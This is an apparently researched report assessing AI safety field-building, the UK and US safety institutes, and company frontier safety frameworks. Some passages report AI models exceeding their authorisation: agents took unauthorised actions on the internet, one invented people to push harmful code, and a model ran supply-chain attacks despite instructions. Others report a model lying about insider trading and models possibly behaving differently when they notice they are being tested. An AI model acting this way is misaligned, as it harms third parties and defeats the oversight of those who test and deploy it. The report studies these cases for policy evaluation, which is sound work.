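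MATS is far more selective and expensive. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). Language models helped screen and score the applications, and research teams ranked the roughly 600 people who reached the last stage. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or METR, and some stay on for another six months or more. MATS pays each fellow $15,000 and provides $12,000 of computing power, a research manager, housing, meals and travel. The pay and computing alone cost about fifty times as much per person as BlueDot's 2022 course.

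MATS has trained more than 450 researchers. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom have full-time AI safety jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. Another count puts the whole field at little more than a thousand people, so either BlueDot taught most of them or, more likely, the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job.

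When jobs are scarce, a fellowship may affect who gets a job in the field without changing how many people have one. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise all the promising juniors. MATS also reported that in a 2025 survey of its alumni, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs. Better skills help the field, but a stronger CV may mainly help the graduate get a job ahead of other applicants.

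Graduates who start organisations create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn worked out his plans for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, while at MATS, and he says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS. But an alumnus who helped found Timaeus, another research group, told MATS that something like the group's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway.

### Two surveys by the main funder

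Coefficient Giving pays for many of these programmes. Its field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The organisation has run two large surveys to find out whether such grants influence people's careers, the first in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy.

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy's staff asked advisers to recommend people with especially promising careers in fields the funder considered important for the long-term future, including AI safety, pandemic prevention and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. It paid each of them $200, or gave the money to charity, for answering questions that typically took about three hours.

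The questionnaire first asked people what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They could name anything since their early teens, and then chose the four most important factors. Later they rated how much each of 34 organisations, writers, groups and forums had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy received 867 answers about the four factors, of which 45–50% were clearly connected with effective altruism or related ideas, while the rest included answers such as "my mom".

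Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the credit they assigned to the 34 listed influences, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received about half of the credit given to local and student groups. All 34 influences came out as net benefits, which is unsurprising because the funder had picked respondents for their success. Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, called it "primarily data about success stories".

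The funder also gave more weight to answers from people whose careers it expected to do more good. OpenAI scored much better on this weighted measure, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI made AI more dangerous would count some of those answers as harms.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and some promising newcomers. It again asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours reports that "over 60%" named a specific field-building project. The table shows the four most common answers and two of the training programmes.

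| Influence | People who named it | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course, later run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

MATS and BlueDot probably matter more now, since the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when both were small. Bergal warns that the 60% may be too high. Her team found some of the 329 through field-building organisations, and people who knew Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of projects it funds.

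### Why influence is not a counterfactual

Even if nobody had exaggerated, the surveys could not show how many people would have worked on AI safety without the programmes. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. He credits several things with changing his path, including a Yudkowsky novel he read at 14, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge and a call with 80,000 Hours. Without any of these four, he might well be in finance today, but any three might have been enough to change his path. Each organisation could truthfully claim him as a success, so adding up their claims would count his career several times.

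An influence can also be important without changing where a person ends up. Catherine Brewer, now a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that meeting people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety brought her interest forward by about six months. A question about the four most important influences does not distinguish an influence that sped someone up by six months from one that changed their whole career. The 2020 questionnaire also asked whether some other event would have had a similar effect, but people can only guess.

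### BlueDot's 20 careers

BlueDot Impact tried to distinguish the careers it changed from those it only helped. Its staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 students on the 2022 course already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked the students up online and sent them a survey, and found that 123 were working on it more or less full time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

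On these figures, the course changed the career direction of at most one in six of its graduates who work on AI safety. It cost about £150,000, or £1,200 for each graduate in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be cheap if the 20 do useful work. 80,000 Hours similarly credits BlueDot's courses with about 100 careers, by assuming that they made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni in the field about 10% more likely to join it.

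The number 20 could be too high or too low. The students described their plans at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT, and BlueDot checked on them more than a year after its release. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety during the excitement over ChatGPT without taking any course. But people often abandon their plans, and some of the 85 might have given up without encouragement. If one in five would have, the course changed 37 careers rather than 20. BlueDot could not check either possibility because it had no comparable group of people who missed the course.

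### Graduates who make AI more powerful

The main objection to training is that it supplies the companies with skilled people who go on to speed up AI. MATS replied in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It also paid less than an industry internship to put off people not interested in safety.

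Data on what MATS alumni went on to do are encouraging but inconsistent. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cited an earlier MATS analysis in which 78% of alumni were doing alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. In the same discussion, a commenter from MATS gave a ratio of 8 to 1, based on data that follow alumni through their careers. The lower ratio is probably the better estimate, because people can move from safety to capabilities years after a fellowship.

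Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. MATS guessed in 2023 that one more fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers. The commenter from MATS now thinks training would break even at about one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though one for every 10 "isn't crazy".

A simple model shows where such numbers might come from. Suppose that *S* people work on safety and *C* on capabilities, and that dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities researchers have done a total of *W* years of work. It arrives after *W*/*C* years, by which time safety researchers have done *S* × *W*/*C* years of work. Training *s* more safety researchers and *c* more capabilities researchers increases the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives only if *s*/*c* is greater than *S*/*C*. If ten people work on capabilities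 for every one who works on safety, the break-even ratio of new safety researchers to new capabilities researchers is 1 to 10. If a hundred do, it is 1 to 100.

The model assumes that all researchers are equally productive and that what matters is how much safety research people finish before dangerous AI arrives. If governments need time to agree on rules, each lost month does more harm than the model implies, and training has to produce more safety researchers to make up for it.

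Suppose that of 90 alumni, 80 work on safety and 10 on capabilities. At the break-even ratio of 1 to 10, the ten capabilities researchers cancel the work of one safety researcher, which leaves a net gain of 79 safety researchers. At 1 to 100, they cancel a tenth of one safety researcher's work, which leaves 79.9. The next two rows of the table use assumptions less favourable to the programme.

| Assumption | Safety | Capabilities | Net gain at 1:10 | Net gain at 1:100 |
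|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 alumni count as reported | 80 | 10 | +79 | +79.9 |
| Training caused only 13 of the safety careers, but all 10 in capabilities | 13 | 10 | +12 | +12.9 |
| Half the safety staff really work on capabilities | 40 | 50 | +35 | +39.5 |

The 13 in the middle row comes from applying BlueDot's proportion, 20 out of 123, to the 80 MATS alumni. Every row shows a net gain because both break-even ratios assume that a capabilities researcher does very little harm. Without that assumption, the conclusion is less secure. In the top row, training would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more harm than eight safety researchers did good. The threshold falls to 1.3 safety researchers in the middle row and 0.8 in the bottom row.

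These guesses are also about typical researchers, and one exceptional person could outweigh hundreds of them. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of field-building, and that anyone who counts it should probably conclude that field-building has done great harm. Habryka replied that anyone who counts costs this broadly must count benefits the same way, including the field's long public record of concern about the danger. He thought it plausible but not obvious that field-building had done net harm. Bergal mostly agreed with his reasoning. She doubted that, without the movement, the world would have used the extra time well, and thought it would have faced the risks "more blindly".

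### Should safety jobs at AI companies count?

The 8 to 1 ratio also depends on what MATS counts as a safety role. In its analysis of the 2025 alumni survey, MATS lists all 15 respondents from one cohort as working for AI safety organisations and 87% of them as working for leading AI companies. These figures may be unreliable, since the accompanying text gives lower shares, but they show how easily one job can fall into both categories.

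Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or puts them in a position to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that places its best graduates at Anthropic or OpenAI may be doing harm even if they all join safety teams.

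One commenter feared that safety researchers might make today's models reliable enough to build on without learning how to control much more capable ones. Safety work could then backfire whether people did it inside or outside a company. The commenter had once believed an extreme version of this argument but no longer did.

The findings of the companies' alignment teams are the best reason to count their jobs as safety work, though the case is stronger for some jobs than others. MATS learned from its interviews that companies employ some people to explore new safety methods and others to build those methods into products. The product engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making a model worse at coding or following instructions, so their work is hard to separate from improving the product. Companies mostly fill the product jobs with their own engineers, which suggests that fellowship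 graduates more often join the research teams. A fair count would classify each graduate by the work they do rather than by employer or job title.

### Comparing applicants near the admission line

The best evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list for summer 2026, and many of them were probably almost as strong as the weakest who received offers. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that information from the applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Selectors therefore can't predict very precisely who will do well, and luck plays a large part in who ends up just above the cutoff. If a larger share of those just above it than of those just below were working on safety five years later, the fellowship would be a likely cause. The same comparison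 would show whether the fellowship sends more people into capabilities work.

One cohort might be enough to detect a large effect. If 80% of 63 people above the line and 60% of 63 below it worked on safety, the gap would be about 2.5 times its standard error. Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about four cohorts, which is less than two years of admissions now that MATS is moving to three fellowships a year.

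The comparison would still need care. Research teams rank their own applicants, so MATS has many admission lines. Some rejected applicants will get a place later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Others will join a rival programme, and the gap will then measure only how much better MATS is than the alternative. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* also warns that rejection can discourage people so much that they leave the field. That would make the fellowship look more useful than it is.

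A lottery among borderline applicants would solve the problem of the many admission lines, but not the scarcity of jobs. If a fellow gets a post that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waiting list, researchers will record a success even though the field is no larger. To account for this, they would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead and how good that person was. 80,000 Hours says the best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best. If so, a fellow who took another applicant's job may still have improved the work.

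## What did creating AI safety institutes achieve?

In November 2023, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. The British institute has become more influential, and critics of the backfire narrative can cite it as a success. Its tests have shown that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking and sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. Safety advocates also had more influence over its staff and research than over the decision to create it.

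### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. The government wanted to build Britain's own expertise in these models and encourage their safe adoption, so the funding was at first partly industrial policy.

The best-known warnings came at about the same time or later. In March, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Within a week, all three had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed it. The Center for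 AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, organised the statement. In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

This sequence suggests that the warnings influenced the summit, but they can hardly explain the original £100 million. Hinton and Bengio also became much more worried after seeing what the new chatbots could do, so the warnings weren't purely a product of early action.

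Sunak had motives of his own. Wikipedia's *UK AI Safety Institute* quotes his wish to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation" and his view that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that required secret national security knowledge. A minister could accept both arguments without believing AI might escape human control.

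The advocates' influence is easiest to see in the taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, along with national security officials. The taskforce also worked with Apollo Research and the evaluators who later became METR. At the summit, Apollo showed that GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, would trade on inside information and then lie about it. Apollo grew out of the MATS fellowship, so in this case a training programme led fairly directly to evidence that governments saw.

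The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Leading AI companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding. On the second day, the taskforce became a permanent institute, still chaired by Hogarth, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Bengio was to lead the institute's first report, as the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* noted.

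| Step in 2023 | Evidence that advocates influenced it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million for a taskforce (April) | Little | ChatGPT; industrial policy |
| Decision to hold a summit (June) | Moderate: it followed the May statement | Sunak's interest in technology; national prestige |
| Choice of staff, advisers and research (June to October) | Strong: several came from the safety field | Advice from security officials |
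| Permanent institute (November) | Indirect, through the taskforce | The summit gave Sunak an occasion to announce one |

### The American institute and the network

The US institute had similar origins but a different fate. President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit began, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute while visiting Britain. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. His appointment is good evidence that the safety field shaped the institute's work, but ChatGPT and concerns about national security also did much to bring about its creation.

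In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. The center kept testing models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's.

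The two bodies still work together. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in July 2026 they published an assessment of the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to AISI, the British institute.

Other countries set up institutes too, and in 2024 they formed an international network. In one exercise, members tested how well AI agents resisted leaking sensitive information or helping with fraud, mainly to improve the tests. By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had also removed "safety" from its name. Shared methods may help a small institute avoid mistakes, but any reduction in risk is hard to trace to the network so far.

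### Money, staff and access

The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By mid-2026 it had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, compared with just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also had priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, according to AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the government promised it another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget.

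Several of the institute's senior staff worked on AI safety before governments took much interest in it. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, is now its chief scientist. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. People who argue that AI safety activism backfired can blame Irving for speeding up chatbots, but a fair account must also include his later work for the government.

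AISI can often test models before their public release, and companies sometimes turn off safeguards so that it can measure a model's capabilities. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But this access depends on voluntary agreements, as Country News notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

### Rapid progress in hacking

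AISI tracks hacking skills by giving models self-contained tasks and estimating how long each would take a human expert. It then estimates the longest task that the best models would complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

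Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out, so a single unusual model does not explain it. The figures for the newest models are much less certain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and these models solved nearly all of them.

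AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved a second range that the first version had failed to solve. No one was defending either range, so the results show what models can do to weakly protected networks.

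AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

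The result is impressive, but a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and there was still no security team watching for intruders, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The network was also smaller and simpler than those of most real organisations. However, the models might have done better with a person guiding them or a bigger computing budget.

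### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents it was testing had taken harmful actions on the real internet. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of these runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

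Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

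AISI contributed to the incident by allowing the agents onto the open internet without monitoring them as they worked. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve by permitted means. In principle, a body created to reduce AI risk could therefore have caused a small backfire. The incident was also useful because it showed that Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had the information to solve the task properly.

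AISI followed up with safer simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra occasionally did so even after AISI explicitly stated which targets were allowed. The simulations give a better comparison between models than the July incident does, but the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

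### What changed because of the findings

Test results reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide what to release, but gives no example.

The companies themselves have reported what are probably the clearest cases of the institutes making AI products safer. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said the same month that the British and American institutes had found ways around its safeguards, one of which led it to redesign part of them. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but the institutes could have contradicted them.

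In December 2025, AISI's parent department, DSIT, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's experts needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later model. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI's reports may have contributed to the improvement, but companies also have their own reasons to prevent misuse and employ their own testers.

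It is also hard to find a case in which AISI's tests caused a company to cancel or delay a release. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, and the model went on sale about two weeks before AISI published its results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter safeguards. OpenAI would probably have added such safeguards without AISI's tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company concluded from its own investigation that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached the most dangerous level on the company's scale for hacking.

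AISI's effect on government is better documented. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The centre acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The test made it more urgent, but the value of the advice depends on how many organisations follow it.

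In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they were highly uncertain. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

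The letter clearly influenced what Burnham said, but he had other reasons to act. He had just spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and hackers using AI had forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The agreement he wants does not yet exist, so any reduction in risk from it is only a possibility.

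| Effect | Evidence that the institutes caused it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic fixed some safeguards | Good: the companies' own statements | Probably a reduction in misuse |
| The cyber security centre issued urgent advice | Good: it cited the Zero Energy test | Depends on who follows the advice |
| Burnham made AI control a priority | Good for his warning, weaker for his policies | Depends on what governments agree |
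| Companies delayed or cancelled releases | Little or none | Unknown |

Britain has not made AISI's tests compulsory. Burnham asked the companies to work with the institute, just as Sunak had three years earlier.

### Four criticisms

Critics say a regulator should not depend on permission from the companies it examines. Under a voluntary system, a company can withhold a model, offer it too late, or provide a version that differs from the one it sells. Differences between versions matter, since a newer version of Mythos Preview solved a range that the first could not. Defenders can reply that AISI has had access to the most powerful models with safeguards switched off, and that a hostile company might fight such access in court for years. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary access, but a weaker one now that the models are much more dangerous. Companies may become less willing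 to cooperate once the tests threaten their profits.

When ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name in 2025, they said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some critics feared that it would also neglect the danger of AI escaping human control in favour of crime and terrorism. Its work since then suggests that it has not. It studies whether models would sabotage safety research, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects through a £27 million programme. The fear seems better founded in the United States, whose own institute has a small budget and whose government is openly hostile to regulation.

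An institute that cannot block a release may also give false reassurance, a plausible harm for which there is little evidence so far. People may assume that a model is safe because the government has tested it, even if the test found serious problems. The British government has encouraged this a little by describing AISI's work as "visible proof" of its commitment to responsible AI. But AISI's main publications of 2026 were alarming, and it told Burnham in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. AISI may even have an incentive to emphasise danger, since its £120 million increase came after a series of frightening incidents.

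Finally, a new government can undo an institute's work. The American institute lost its name and much of its original purpose within months of Trump's return to office. The British one has fared better under a Conservative prime minister and then two Labour ones, and its budget has grown. Advocates helped shape both institutes, so national politics explains the difference between them better than anything the advocates did.

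### How much credit do the advocates deserve?

Without early action, Britain would probably still have created some AI body after ChatGPT. The £100 million came before the May statement, and the security services would have wanted to know whether AI could help hackers. But that body might have concentrated on helping British businesses use AI, or started testing later.

The institute's best-known results came in 2026. If Britain had not opened the institute until mid-2025, it would have lost about 20 months of testing but could still have published most of these findings. They might have been less reliable, though, because AISI had been building harder hacking tests since 2023 and learning from earlier ones. The hacking results are also the easiest to replace, since the cyber security centre could have hired people to do similar tests.

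AISI's work on agents that exceed their instructions is a stronger candidate for a success of early action. The July discovery came partly by luck, when ordinary security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the day in August when AISI made the incident public. But measuring how often successive models misbehave in this way required people who already considered such behaviour worth studying, and the safety field had spent years training them.

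Habryka's rule also applies here. Anyone who counts harms broadly must count benefits the same way, so critics who blame advocates for ChatGPT must also give them some credit for the government attention that ChatGPT attracted, and therefore for the institutes that resulted.

On the evidence so far, the advocates deserve much of the credit for the British institute's expertise and its interest in loss of control, but less for its existence. That is a real success, but modest compared with the largest harms critics allege. Fixing some safeguards and informing ministers could not make up for several years of dangerous acceleration unless governments also used what they learned to restrain the companies.

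## Have companies' frontier safety frameworks changed what they do?

AISI can test a model, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. Safety advocates hoped that companies would restrain themselves through frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities. The frameworks have led Anthropic and OpenAI to add expensive safeguards. But security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses in 2026 at least as well as its framework does, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

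### How an if-then commitment works

A framework combines a capability threshold, an evaluation and a required safeguard. The threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company evaluates each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the company must have safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that makes the model hard to steal. In the strictest frameworks, a company that can't provide the safeguards must withhold the model or stop training it.

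People who thought dangerous AI was close could agree on such a rule with people who thought it was decades away. The first group would expect the rule to apply soon, and the second could accept it because they would expect it to impose no burden for decades.

METR, which began inside a research centre that Christiano founded, developed the idea of frontier safety frameworks and worked with Anthropic on the first one. Under METR's proposal, companies would "gate scaling on concrete evaluations and empirical observations", according to *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by one of the proposal's co-authors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would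 need them.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the capability thresholds to two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open up new routes. The thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

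Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California did so with SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

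| Rule | What companies must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a safety report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
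| EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Give regulators a framework and a report on each model; go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the EU's AI Act |

The full duties in California and New York apply only to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show some other way of complying with the AI Act, which is binding.

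All three leave companies to set their own thresholds. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but the company can loosen the framework first if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU code comes closest to METR's original idea, since signatories must not proceed when they find the risks unacceptable. The company still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

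When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it counted these laws among the policy's successes. It also said that it meets the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A court would therefore not necessarily enforce the promises in the policy that attracted the most attention.

### Safeguards that followed the thresholds

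Anthropic has the longest record of applying a framework. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, at a reasonable cost. Other companies later adopted similar classifiers.

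This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and the company might have added some of the safeguards anyway, since no company wants its chatbot to help a terrorist. But a fixed rule gave staff who wanted better safeguards a reason to demand them before a launch rather than after.

Anthropic also amended its security standard on 14 May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one. That may be right, but a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rule can make compliance easier at the last moment.

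Anthropic had disclosed small failures earlier, in a 2024 review published on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It said that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

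The clearest evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI acted before reaching a final verdict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

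After 7 August, OpenAI also extended its automatic checks to every use of Astra with tools. Before then, it ran them during training and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The checks add an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever they cover, which a company that cared only about speed would not choose to pay.

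Astra received stricter treatment than other models because of its position on the framework's scale. The July attack on Hugging Face had already made OpenAI more cautious, but it doesn't explain the difference, since Astra took no part in the attack, as OpenAI stated in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as the most capable it had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful hacking tools to a small group. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. So the framework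 affected how OpenAI built and sold Astra, but did not delay its release for long.

### What stopped the training?

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026, for different reasons.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Immediate cause | Role of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Research workloads that could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Little |
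| From 7 August | Astra workloads that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's possible Critical ability | Strong |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack and Astra's ability | Shared |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet through a configuration error | Little |
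| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not met OpenAI's safety standards | Unclear |

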